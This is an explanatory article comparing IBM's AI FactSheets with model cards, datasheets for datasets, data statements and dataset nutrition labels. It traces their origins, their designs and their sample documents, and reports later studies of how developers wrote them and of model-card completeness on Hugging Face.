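# IBM's AI FactSheets compared with model cards and datasheets for datasets

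## The documents proposed in 2018 and 2019

AI documentation is a standard written record attached to a dataset, a model or a finished AI product so that people who did not build it can judge whether it suits their purpose. In 2018 several research groups proposed such records within a few months of one another. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form for datasets, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one for trained models. *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, proposed a form for whole AI services. IBM soon renamed this form the FactSheet. Two other proposals from that year, the data statement and the dataset nutrition label, also deal with datasets.

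A dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model. A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a score. An AI service is a function that customers call over a network, and it may combine several models trained on several datasets.

Hind and colleagues use speech as an example to explain the difference between a model and a service. A simple service takes a recording and returns a transcript. A more complex one returns the recording in another language, which requires the supplier to chain several models together. One recognises the speech, another translates it, another may gauge the speaker's tone, and the last synthesises a voice. Each model is trained on its own data, perhaps recordings paired with transcripts for the recogniser and sentences paired with their translations for the translator. The customer sees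 only the audio that goes in and the audio that comes out. The proposals differ first of all in whether they document the data, the model or the service.

### The problem the authors shared

By 2018, a programmer with little training in machine learning could download a well-known dataset or a pretrained model, or rent one from a cloud company, often with no description of its limits. Gebru and colleagues worried that people without expertise in the data's subject would misuse it unintentionally. They cited commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. A customer who knew only the average accuracy would not have known about this difference.

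*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) illustrates the same problem with an invented case. An American university hospital builds a system that spots outbreaks of infectious disease in Twitter posts, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. In Abuja the system misses local trends, and doctors order needless tests. After a long search, the developers trace the fault to a third-party component that picks out the posts written in English. It was trained only on edited American and British text, so it discarded most of what people in Abuja write. The component's documentation didn't describe its training data, and neither hospital knew to ask.

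Bender and Friedman cite two surveys of papers from language-technology conferences, which found that between 33% and 81% did not name the language they studied (it always appeared to be English). For *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey in which 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for examining data before building a model. They caution that the survey had limited reach and leaned towards private-sector workers in America and Europe, so the figure is only a rough indication.

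Hind and colleagues looked at the problem as one in the market for AI services. Many businesses that buy these services cannot evaluate them, the supplier knows far more than the buyer, and a bad choice costs the buyer money.

### The order of events

Gebru and colleagues released their draft in March 2018 and marked it as work in progress. In the abstract, they proposed the datasheet for "public datasets, commercial APIs, and pretrained models" (an API is an interface that lets one program call another). But their questions concern datasets, and they closed by urging others to develop a "datasheet for models". Holland and colleagues released the nutrition label in May.

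Data statements are harder to place in chronological order. Bender and Friedman had given talks on earlier versions since November 2017, and an anonymous draft was online by March 2018. They submitted the paper to a journal in May, and it came out in December, after the first IBM paper. It is among the earliest of the five proposals if dated from the talks.

The IBM paper, by Hind and six colleagues, appeared in August 2018 and used the term "supplier's declaration of conformity" throughout. The name "factsheets" came with the public announcement, in which Aleksandra Mojsilović, one of the seven authors, described them as voluntary, VentureBeat reported at the time. Mitchell and eight colleagues, including Gebru, who was by then at Google, proposed model cards in October and presented them at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Their paper listed the IBM proposal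 among documents that describe datasets, which was not its intended purpose.

The IBM group then expanded its paper, replaced the old term with "FactSheet" in the questions themselves, and grew to thirteen authors. The journal version, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), added a fourteenth. Later writers therefore usually cite "Arnold et al." for a proposal that first appeared under Hind's name.

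Michael Hind led the AI FactSheets project, but public sources do not show who contributed what to the founding paper. Hind is an author of every version. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, state that he "leads the AI FactSheets project". On his staff page, *Michael Hind*, IBM credits him and his colleagues with launching AI FactSheets as a commercial offering. The order of names on the papers does not show who led the work, because it is alphabetical or nearly so in every version. The first paper lists seven names alphabetically from Hind to Varshney, the expanded version lists thirteen with one out of order, and the journal version lists fourteen alphabetically from Arnold to Varshney.

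### The datasheet

Gebru and colleagues based their datasheets for datasets on those used in electronics, where every component, from a resistor to a processor, comes with a datasheet that gives its operating temperatures, tolerances and test results. These details matter because the same kind of part can be safe in one machine and dangerous in another. For example, a power resistor in a high-voltage system has to meet temperature limits that hardly matter for a small resistor on a computer's motherboard. Datasets are also reused for different purposes, and one that suits one use may be unsuitable for another.

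Their datasheet is a document of three to five pages that the dataset's creators write, and the March 2018 draft has seven groups of questions:

- motivation (why the creators made the dataset, and who paid)
- composition (what the examples are and how many there are)
- collection process (who gathered the data, how, over what period, and from what larger population)
- preprocessing (what the creators cleaned or removed, and whether they kept the raw data)
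- distribution (licences, fees and access restrictions)
- maintenance (who hosts the data, and how users will learn of corrections)
- legal and ethical considerations (consent, privacy and possible harm to the people in the data)

A later revision of "Datasheets for Datasets" removed the separate heading for legal and ethical questions and added one on uses, so there were still seven. The paper's authors filled in two sample datasheets, one for a collection of face photographs and one for a collection of film reviews, and marked in red whatever they could not find out.

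"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges a weakness in its analogy between datasets and electronic components. An electronics builder would not buy a part without a datasheet, and a manufacturer writes one partly to limit its liability if the part fails. Neither pressure applied to datasets in 2018. Practitioners were already training models on undocumented data, and when a model does harm, it is difficult to trace the fault to the dataset.

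### The model card

A model card is shorter, at one or two pages, and focuses mainly on test results. Mitchell and colleagues propose nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might affect the model's performance, such as the age of the person in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The developer lists them, explains which ones the tests covered, and breaks down the results by factor.

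In disaggregated evaluation, the developer reports results separately for different groups of people or conditions instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for both single characteristics and combinations, and they use a court case to explain why. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges observed that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in the factories. Hiring figures broken down only by sex or only by race would have hidden that Black women had no chance of a job.

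"Model Cards for Model Reporting" draws on more varied industrial precedents than "Datasheets for Datasets". It cites hardware datasheets, crash tests and drug trials. Crash tests began using female dummies only after researchers had found that women suffered more serious head injuries in side impacts, and the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. The part of the card on unsuitable uses borrows from warning labels on food and toys.

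One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men than in women. The paper concludes that the program would work for an app that collects fun moments but might not suit a diverse audience. The paper could not report results by skin type because the photographs had no labels for it. Disaggregated evaluation can only compare groups that are labelled in the test data, and in 2018 suitable test sets were scarce.

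The other card covers versions 1 and 5 of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did far better. A card written for version 1 would have misled anyone using version 5, so "Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for a new card with every release.

### The FactSheet and the supplier's declaration of conformity

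Hind and colleagues borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration of conformity from product regulation. This is a supplier's own written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. It identifies the product and its version, lists the tests and their results, and is signed by a responsible person at the company. Telecommunications and transport firms use these declarations.

A supplier usually tests its own product before issuing a declaration, whereas third-party certification requires testing by an independent body. Often no law requires the supplier to publish its results. In the United States, a manufacturer of consumer goods may in many cases declare that its product meets the safety rules, but a children's product must be tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. Hind and colleagues wanted declarations for AI to be voluntary. They hoped competition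 would make them customary, as it had with Energy Star labels on appliances, and expected certification only where the stakes were highest. They thought compulsory outside testing could stifle a young industry.

A declaration of conformity needs a standard to conform to, and IBM's FactSheets paper acknowledges that hardly any existed for AI services. Suppliers could choose metrics and test conditions that made their services look good. Until the field agreed on tests, a FactSheet could organize a supplier's disclosures but could not be a declaration of conformity in the regulatory sense.

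The FactSheet questions fall into five categories. Under purpose, the supplier explains what the service is for, who uses it and whether a person checks the output before it is used. Performance covers the test data, the results and whether an outsider could repeat the tests. Safety covers unintended harm, including bias, outputs that no one can explain, and "concept drift", the gradual divergence between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Security covers deliberate attacks and the protection of users' data. Lineage covers the data, models, settings and test results behind each version of the service, so that an auditor can work out what was running on a given day. It also includes a datasheet for each training dataset, if one exists.

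Suppliers may answer "Proprietary" or "N/A". The paper's sample FactSheet, for a fictitious company that verifies fingerprints, shows how much discretion this gives them. The company reports an equal error rate of 3.7% (the rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common). It admits that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, and that someone it wrongly rejects has no redress. It answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors drift. It checked for bias by testing its own staff and other office workers in the building, not people with worn or cut fingertips. A careful buyer could learn from this FactSheet that the fairness test was poor, but only because the company disclosed whom it tested.

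### Data statements and the nutrition label

Bender and Friedman designed the data statement only for collections of speech and text, so they could be more specific than Gebru and colleagues about people. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing these texts over others, names the variety of the language (English as spoken in Palo Alto, say) and describes the speakers by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class. It describes the annotators, who label the data, in the same way, because their background affects what they perceive. It also covers the speech situation, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recording. The precedent is psychological and medical studies, which describe their participants. Bender and Friedman propose a long statement for each dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every later paper that uses it. One of their sample statements covers about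 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. They could describe the 16 expert annotators in detail, including their native languages and income levels, but knew little about the 1,065 crowdworkers beyond their country of residence. They estimate that a statement takes two or three hours to write once the facts are available.

The nutrition label is closer to a dashboard. Holland and colleagues modelled it on the "Nutrition Facts" panel that American law has required on many foods since 1990, and meant it to help people compare several datasets quickly before choosing one. The prototype has seven separate modules, of which only basic metadata is compulsory. People write the descriptions of origin and variables, while software can calculate the statistics and plot pairs of variables against each other. Another module compares the data with an outside reference such as the census. The team tried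 the label on a database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals, compiled by the newsroom ProPublica. The census module showed a slight positive correlation between payments and white postal areas. This is a reason to investigate further but does not establish bias, and it depends on the census figures being sound. The prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second version, and Consumer Reports describes a third, with users in healthcare and humanitarian work.

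## What the founding papers say about scope, audience and lifecycle

The three documents overlap more than you might expect from their names. A model card has sections on training and test data, and a FactSheet includes questions about both datasets and models. Two of the papers changed between versions, and the table uses the later text of each. Hind and colleagues make their fullest case for documenting services in the expanded text of February 2019. Gebru and colleagues reworked their questions over roughly a year, so the January 2020 text differs from the 2018 draft.

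| | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One dataset | One release of a trained model | A finished service, including its models and data |
| Main readers | The dataset's creators and users | Seven groups, from developers to people the model affects | Developers who build on the service |
| Stages | The dataset's motivation through to its maintenance | The release, with a new card for each later one | Purpose and training through to monitoring, retraining and security |
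| Automation | The authors reject it | The authors take no position | The authors expect it for nearly the whole document |
| Secrecy | Creators may skip questions that do not apply | Developers may withhold proprietary details | "Proprietary" is a valid answer |
| Proof | The creators' own account | The developers' integrity, helped by public test data | The supplier's own tests, with questions about outside testing |

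### Scope

Hind and colleagues give three reasons for documenting the service as well as its data and models. Developers build applications by calling services and never handle the models and datasets inside them. Most people who build a service are data scientists, while most who buy it are software developers, so buyers need the facts in a standard form. Finally, a system can be unsafe even if all its components are safe, or safe even if some of them are not.

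The claim about components matters most because, if it were false, a buyer could collect a datasheet and a model card for every part of a service and would not need the FactSheet. Hind and colleagues give no example to support this claim and cite no study.

Suppose the recogniser, translator and voice synthesiser in their speech-translation service each handle 95% of their inputs correctly and fail independently. All three would succeed on only about 86% of recordings (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and no single model's card would show that figure. The real result could be worse, because developers may have tested the translator on edited sentences, whereas the recogniser passes it unpunctuated transcripts with occasional missing words. If the missing word is "not", even a faultless translator will give the customer the opposite of what the speaker said.

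A sceptic could reply that the translator was never safe for such input, and that a good model card would have listed it as an unsuitable use. This objection has some merit. In Bender and Friedman's invented case of the hospital in Abuja, a description of one component's training data would have been enough to warn the buyer. Electronics engineers also rely on documents about parts. In their 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues reprint a capacitor datasheet with an operating range of −40 to 85 °C and a limit on how far the capacitance may shift after 2,000 hours under load. Within such limits, an engineer can use the part in many different circuits. In 2018 nobody could state limits that precise for a dataset or a translation model, so the buyer of an AI service had more reason to want tests of the whole service.

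The program that scores comments for toxicity is an example of the opposite case, where a faulty component is used in a fairly safe system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for helping human moderators and advise against fully automated moderation. Version 1 had trouble with words such as "gay", so a website that deleted every comment above a certain score would have removed harmless ones. The model would do much less damage if a moderator read each flagged comment first. Its developers can recommend human review on a model card, but only the supplier of the finished service can report whether it happens. Hind and colleagues include a question about this.

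The FactSheets paper also argues, less convincingly, that a service can undergo tests that make no sense for a dataset alone, such as tests of accuracy on new data or resistance to deliberate attack. This distinguishes services from datasets but not from models, because a developer can run the same tests on a single model. The argument dates from August 2018, two months before model cards appeared.

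The second sample FactSheet is a better example of why to document a service rather than its individual models. It describes a fictitious company, DataTrendly, that tracks trending topics on social media and builds a new model for each customer query. The company couldn't practically write a model card for each one, so it can only document the service. However, DataTrendly answers "N/A" to most of the questions about drift because each query gets its own model, and it performs no bias checks of its own.

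A FactSheet also depends on the other documents. Hind and colleagues want datasheets for the test data as well as the training data. Where no datasheet for the training data exists, the supplier should answer the datasheet's questions itself. If the service contains parts from other companies, the supplier needs facts from those companies too. In the fingerprint sample, the datasets have no datasheets, and the fictitious company does not answer the datasheet questions itself. It states that it did no "further due diligence" on the training data.

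### Audience

Gebru and colleagues write mainly for people who create datasets and people who use them. Creators come first because the questions are meant to make them think about their own work. Users need enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Policymakers, consumer advocates, people whose data is in the dataset and people affected by the resulting models may also find a datasheet useful, but the questions are not designed around them.

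Mitchell and colleagues list a wider audience of seven groups: machine learning practitioners, developers of other models, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, people who know some machine learning and want to adapt a model, and people the model affects, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

These readers can want different things from the same model. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of a surveillance system, the people who run it may care most about false negatives (cases it misses), while the people under surveillance may care more about false positives (cases it wrongly detects). So the developer should report both rates and explain which one took priority during development.

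One or two pages probably can't serve all seven groups. The toxicity card, for example, gives its results as pinned AUC. AUC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The pinned version calculates this for comments that mention a particular group, mixed with a background sample of other comments. A machine learning practitioner can use this number, but a person whose comment a website has just blocked probably can't without help.

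Hind and colleagues write for a narrower audience, developers who buy services from data scientists. People affected by a service appear mainly in questions, such as whether they consented and whether they have any redress. The section on lineage is an exception, where Hind and colleagues want users, affected people and regulators to be able to audit the systems behind a service.

The sample FactSheets are hard to understand for the developers they are meant to help. In one, a fingerprint company reports "FMR100 = 6.0%" to a lock manufacturer. It defines FMR100 elsewhere in the document, but only in other technical terms.

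### Lifecycle

Datasheets, like FactSheets, cover a lifecycle. Gebru and colleagues arrange their questions to follow a dataset from motivation to maintenance. They recommend that creators read the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data, then answer them afterwards, and that they answer the questions on distribution and maintenance before releasing the dataset. Creators can then change their plans if a question exposes a problem. Gebru and colleagues also removed the separate section on law and ethics and placed its questions at the relevant stages, because product teams were more likely to answer them there.

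The maintenance questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" extend beyond the dataset's release to cover corrections, additions by other people, support for older versions and any limit on how long the creators may keep personal data. They apply only to the dataset, so its creators are not expected to track what happens to models that other people train on it.

A model card describes a model at the time of release. Mitchell and colleagues ask for the model's date and version, and how it differs from earlier versions. For the card on a toxicity classifier, the developers tested versions 1 and 5 on artificial sentences, made by inserting the names of different groups into the same templates. Real comments about some groups are disproportionately toxic, so testing on them could make it hard to separate the classifier's bias from the pattern in the data.

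The card covers only those two versions. The model improved between them because the team behind the classifier applied techniques to reduce the bias, which it described elsewhere. The card shows that the model improved, but not which step improved it. The template also has no question about monitoring between releases.

FactSheets add most in their coverage of the lifecycle. Hind and colleagues ask whether the service learns from new data, whether a person supervises the retraining, whether the supplier repeats its tests (including those for bias) and whether it warns customers when their data differs from the training data. They also want a record of what triggers retraining and ask what the supplier would do after a security breach.

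Hind and colleagues treat the FactSheet as a series of versions that can't be altered once issued. When the service changes, the supplier issues a new version and keeps the old ones. DataTrendly does this about every six months, lists the sections that have changed and keeps earlier versions online. Hind and colleagues also imagine software posting each version to a blockchain, a shared ledger that resists later changes. That would stop a supplier from quietly rewriting its past claims, but it would also preserve any false ones.

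### The dispute over automation

Gebru and colleagues want people, not software, to write datasheets. They think much of the benefit comes from the writing, because someone who has to explain how they collected their data may notice a problem with it. Their 2018 draft did suggest using an interactive survey to generate the datasheet, but the dataset's creator would still have had to answer the questions.

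Hind and colleagues expect software to produce nearly the entire FactSheet as developers build and run the service. This suits the document's purpose as a record, because a supplier may retrain a service many times and is unlikely to rewrite dozens of answers by hand each time.

The samples contain some evidence for both views. In the 2018 draft, the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs, gives the number of people as 5,749 in the text but 5,649 in a summary table. The text's figure matches its breakdown of 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one. A program would not have made this mistake. But one FactSheet question is about the trade-offs between people's rights and the supplier's business interests. No build system contains the answer, so "nearly the entire" looks too optimistic even for IBM's own questions.

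Much of the disagreement disappears if software supplies the counts, versions and test scores, and people answer the questions that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss automation directly, but their position on ethics is close to the one in "Datasheets for Datasets". They think ethical deliberation is worthwhile even when it produces no precise solution.

### Secrecy and proof

All three papers allow for confidential information. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a detailed datasheet could expose a company to legal trouble or give away a competitive advantage, but they made no special provision for such cases. Mitchell and colleagues do not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. If the training data is secret, they ask for at least the basic distribution of groups within it. In their toxicity card, they describe the training data as proprietary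 but name two of its sources (Wikipedia and the *New York Times*) and explain that crowdworkers labelled the comments.

Hind and colleagues expect suppliers to disclose some information even when they answer "Proprietary." In their example, a company that sells software for detecting fraud in health insurance claims may withhold the details of its algorithm, but it should still name the general type and provide sample outputs with explanations. The sample fingerprint FactSheet falls short of this standard because the company often answers only "Proprietary." Even that answer has some value, because a buyer can see what the supplier has declined to disclose and ask about it, which is harder when the question is left out.

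None of the papers provides for an independent check of every claim. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators how they verified that a sample is representative, but rely on the creators' own answer. Their 2018 draft also asked whether a dataset complied with the EU's data protection law, but after advice from lawyers they replaced such questions with factual ones, so that creators would not have to make legal judgements. IBM originally modelled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which consists of that kind of judgement.

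Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They thought it unlikely that standards would soon prevent misleading cards, so they also recommended outside audits. They wanted developers to test on public datasets, which would let others repeat the tests. Hind and colleagues asked whether an outsider had tested the service and whether one could. Anyone could test the fingerprint service by sending the public test images through the customer interface, but no outsider had done so. Only DataTrendly's customers could check its results in full.

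### Three samples compared

The sample documents show what a reader could learn from each about consent, errors by group and changes after retraining. Because they describe different products, comparing them cannot establish which format is best.

The datasheet is the clearest about consent. The photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild came from news articles that software had gathered from the web. Gebru and colleagues state that nobody told the people in them that their faces would go into a dataset, or asked their permission. They judge the risk of harm to be minimal because the photographs were already public, which is debatable, but they also advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. The smiling-detector card notes only that the faces belong to celebrities. The FactSheet has the most detailed questions, including a request for the consent form, but the fingerprint company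 replies that its training data came from databases on the internet. The company is more forthcoming about its users, whose fingerprints it keeps only if they report a problem and agree, and deletes after retraining.

A datasheet can show who is in a dataset, but it cannot give error rates, because a dataset makes no predictions. Labeled Faces in the Wild is 77.5% male and 83.5% white, so white males make up at least 61% of the people in it (77.5 + 83.5 − 100). Only 1.57% are aged 20 or under. A developer who tests a face recogniser on this dataset should not expect the average result to hold for Black women or children.

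The smiling-detector card gives error rates by age, by gender and by the two combined, with the statistical uncertainty of each. Mitchell and colleagues use four rates because different kinds of error affect different groups. The false negative rate, the share of smiling faces that the program misses, shows that it does worse on men as a whole. The false discovery rate, the share of faces labelled as smiling that are not, shows that it does worse on older men. Neither problem is visible in the rates for the whole test set, which all lie between 4% and 14%.

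The fingerprint company gives no figures for the groups its service handles less well, and its equal error rate of 3.7% applies at only one setting. A fingerprint matcher typically scores how alike two prints are, and the supplier chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising that minimum admits fewer impostors but rejects more legitimate users. The company's service rejects 6.0% of legitimate users if it admits only 1% of impostors, and 12.4% if it admits none. In a call centre where 1,000 employees scan a finger each morning, the three settings would turn away about 37, 60 and 124 of them at the first attempt.

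The company does not state which cut-off it uses, and the service returns only a match or a non-match. Mitchell and colleagues ask for the cut-off and the reason for choosing it, but the FactSheet has no such question. The FactSheet does include a question about speed, which neither of the other documents covers. The answer is an average of 0.44 seconds per match, which is useful to someone building a lock.

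Users of Labeled Faces in the Wild can follow changes through a mailing list and a page of corrections, and its hosts intend to keep supporting older versions. The smiling-detector card covers version 1 and contains no plan for a second. The fingerprint company plans to retrain with customers' data for version 1.8 and to issue a new FactSheet then. Each quarter, an employee visits customers and tests the service on a few people, but the trend in the results is confidential, so a buyer cannot tell whether the algorithm is getting worse. The company also treats the date of the last model update and that update's effect on performance as "Proprietary", although elsewhere it dates its current algorithm to April 2010, seven years before it released the cloud service.

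## What happened when people wrote and read the documents

The people who invented the formats also wrote the sample documents, so the samples are weak evidence of how an ordinary developer would cope with writing one. IBM's researchers studied this question for FactSheets in 2019. Researchers have since studied model cards on a far larger scale, but they have studied datasheets less.

### Developers try the FactSheet questions

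For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed six data scientists, half of them from IBM's research and development organisation. One wanted a FactSheet to help make sense of an inherited model that did badly on new data. Another had to explain a model's performance to a manager with no background in statistics. Three of the six wanted to compare models.

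The team then recruited nine IBM developers and gave each a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers. Each developer wrote a FactSheet for their own model, to help strangers choose a model in an online marketplace, and could add or drop questions. Six of the nine later filled in a ten-question version in one-hour sessions with a researcher. They liked the shorter form but still found the task difficult and slow.

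Developers found the documents hard to write partly because they forgot how they had transformed their training data or which settings they had tried. In one case, a data scientist had cut a table of only 1,000 rows from 25 columns to 12. Recovering the transformations took several hours over two days, even though the data scientist was still available. They were found in an old code notebook.

Most developers assumed that bias did not affect their model and marked the question about it as not applicable, even where further questioning showed that it might. Hind and colleagues add that a developer who knows about bias metrics may report that the data has no protected variables, such as race. That answer can be true but misleading, because another variable, such as postcode, may be closely correlated with race.

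Developers also struggled to guess what their readers would need. The developer of a translation model reported its BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, because other translation researchers would expect it, but a buyer might never have heard of it. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions, both where the readers were known. A human resources team had a fixed group of people who approved its salary models each year, and banks had specialists who wrote documents of about 100 pages for regulators whose criteria were known.

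These results are relevant to the founding authors' disagreement about automation. Software can record accuracy scores and data transformations as they happen, which would have saved the two days of searching. People still have to answer the questions that need judgement, but they don't always answer them well, as the responses to the bias question showed. Hind and colleagues suggest that software could break up the questions developers often mark as not applicable, leading them through smaller questions until they reach a considered answer.

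Interviews and writing sessions can reveal causes that a finished document doesn't show, such as a forgotten step or a question dismissed too quickly. But these involved only nine developers from one company, so they can't show how common each problem is.

### From a questionnaire to a method

IBM responded by giving up the fixed questionnaire. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience of writing FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, from language translation to crop-yield prediction. Some covered a single model and others a service containing several. The group concluded that no one set of questions would suit them all. They recommend that an organisation instead design its own set of questions for particular readers, called a FactSheet Template, and say it may need several.

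Richards and colleagues explain their seven-step method with two imaginary employees. Priya is a data scientist who builds a model, and Carmen is a validator who tests it before it goes into use. A "FactSheets team" runs the process.

1. The team asks Carmen how she works now, what she will decide with the FactSheet's help, and how much she knows about the algorithms and the subject.
2. It asks Priya what she could usefully record, preferably about one recent or difficult model, and what she did that nobody else knows about.
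3. It drafts the template, and decides for each question whether a person or a tool will supply the answer.
4. It fills in the template itself, to catch gaps and jargon early.
5. Priya and the others who worked on the model enter the real facts.
6. Carmen goes through the FactSheet item by item as if she were doing her job. She notes what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, and ranks the information by importance.
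7. The team starts again for other readers, such as regulators or sales staff.

The method can start with a 30-minute conversation with one person in each role. Its first two steps address the problem of writers not knowing who will read the document. But FactSheets are harder to compare when every organisation writes its own questions, and many people in the 2019 study wanted to compare them. Richards and colleagues accept that their method will not lead organisations to a common template. The method also makes the FactSheet less like a supplier's declaration of conformity, which depends on a shared standard.

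The change also made FactSheets harder to distinguish from model cards. For the Model Asset eXchange, IBM's open-source catalogue of models, the group used a template with almost the same ten questions as in 2019. They cover the model's purpose, data, inputs and outputs, test results, strengths and weaknesses, and whether its decisions can be explained. They omit retraining, security breaches, consent and earlier versions, which were among the clearest differences between the original FactSheet and a model card.

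A different template can bring such questions back. Richards and colleagues imagine a city that uses an object detector from the catalogue in a service that sorts residents' photographs of street damage and sends out repair crews. The city's ethics board would ask about data handling and compliance with European privacy law. It might also ask whether the service does worse on photographs of crowded streets, which could send more repairs to richer, less crowded areas. So by 2020, a FactSheet's coverage of the lifecycle depended on who had designed its template.

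### The method in a healthcare organisation

Piorkowski and colleagues tested the method over three months with a healthcare AI organisation. Its staff, who had no training in designing for users, documented four models. The first, a set of models that the study counted as one, helped people investigating fraud in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, to find relevant policy text. The second predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay and was already in its 21st version. The third, still in development, predicted surgical complications. The fourth identified groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did. These figures come from the 2024 revision of the study, which reports 17 interviews with 16 people, six who wrote FactSheets and ten who read them.

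To save time, one writer skipped the first step, talking to readers, and started from an example on IBM's website. He then had to rewrite much of the document because it lacked what readers needed, and the rest of the team decided to talk to readers first. Those conversations led to new fields, including regulatory requirements and the model's maturity. The team reused the first model's template for the other three, although the models were quite different.

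Each writer spent between 6 and 24 hours on a model. The individual figures add up to a little over 100 hours for all four, not counting the readers' time, and two of the FactSheets were still drafts. Arranging meetings with readers was the burden writers mentioned most often.

Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheet to their earlier documentation. The tenth already knew the mortality model's documents and saw no advantage in a new one. Readers rated the FactSheets highly for completeness, clarity and layout, but seven named something missing. A business analyst wanted to know what counted as a good score, a researcher wanted details of data cleaning, and a regulatory specialist wanted the known risks. These differences support the case for tailoring, although most readers may still find something missing from a tailored document.

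The nine-out-of-ten preference for FactSheets is weaker evidence than it appears. The study's three authors all work for IBM, co-wrote the 2019 FactSheets paper, and conducted the interviews themselves. They interviewed readers about only two of the models. Above all, the readers were comparing the FactSheet with scattered files. One described being sent from colleague to colleague in search of an old spreadsheet. A model card or datasheet kept in one place might have pleased them just as much, but the study tested neither. A field study like this can show that people are able to use a method at work and how much effort it takes. Researchers would need a comparison group to show that FactSheets work better than the alternatives, and an audit to show that their contents are true.

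### Where to find FactSheets and model cards

IBM has since launched AI FactSheets as a commercial product, but its customers have no general duty to publish their FactSheets. The public collections that Richards and colleagues describe, the Model Asset eXchange entries and the examples on the AI FactSheets 360 website, are both IBM's own. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how people fill in FactSheets in practice.

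Model cards are much easier to study because of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. As Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, the site displays each model's README file (a text file of notes) under the label "Model Card" without checking its contents. A "model card" on Hugging Face may therefore contain very little of what Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

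In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues used software to search for keywords in every model card on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of the 74,970 models on the site, 32,111 (about 43%) had cards, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Most cards described the training, but few covered limitations or test results.

| Section of the card | All cards with the section | 100 most downloaded models |
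|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Model cards that reported results tended to give one figure for the whole test set. They rarely included the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues had made central to their proposal.

Model cards have since become more common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for more than 1.2 million of 1.86 million models (67%). Of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

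The content has not kept pace. Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of other models, and Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's card is on average about half as long as the original's. The cards of about 30% of adapted models contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". This matters because an adapted model can inherit the original's flaws and acquire new ones from its extra training.

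Estimates of how complete model cards are vary widely with the method. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool that converts a model's public information into a machine-readable inventory. Across 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, the tool could fill an average of only 19.5% of the fields for model-card information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 selected cards covered evaluation metrics and roughly 60% covered unsuitable uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

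Differences in the samples and tests probably explain more of the gap than any sudden improvement does. Popular models have fuller cards, and a tool may miss a limitation that the developer explained in ordinary prose. Counts are the best evidence of what developers leave out across a whole site, but finding a keyword doesn't show whether a statement is accurate or useful. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between how complete a card is and how good the model is.

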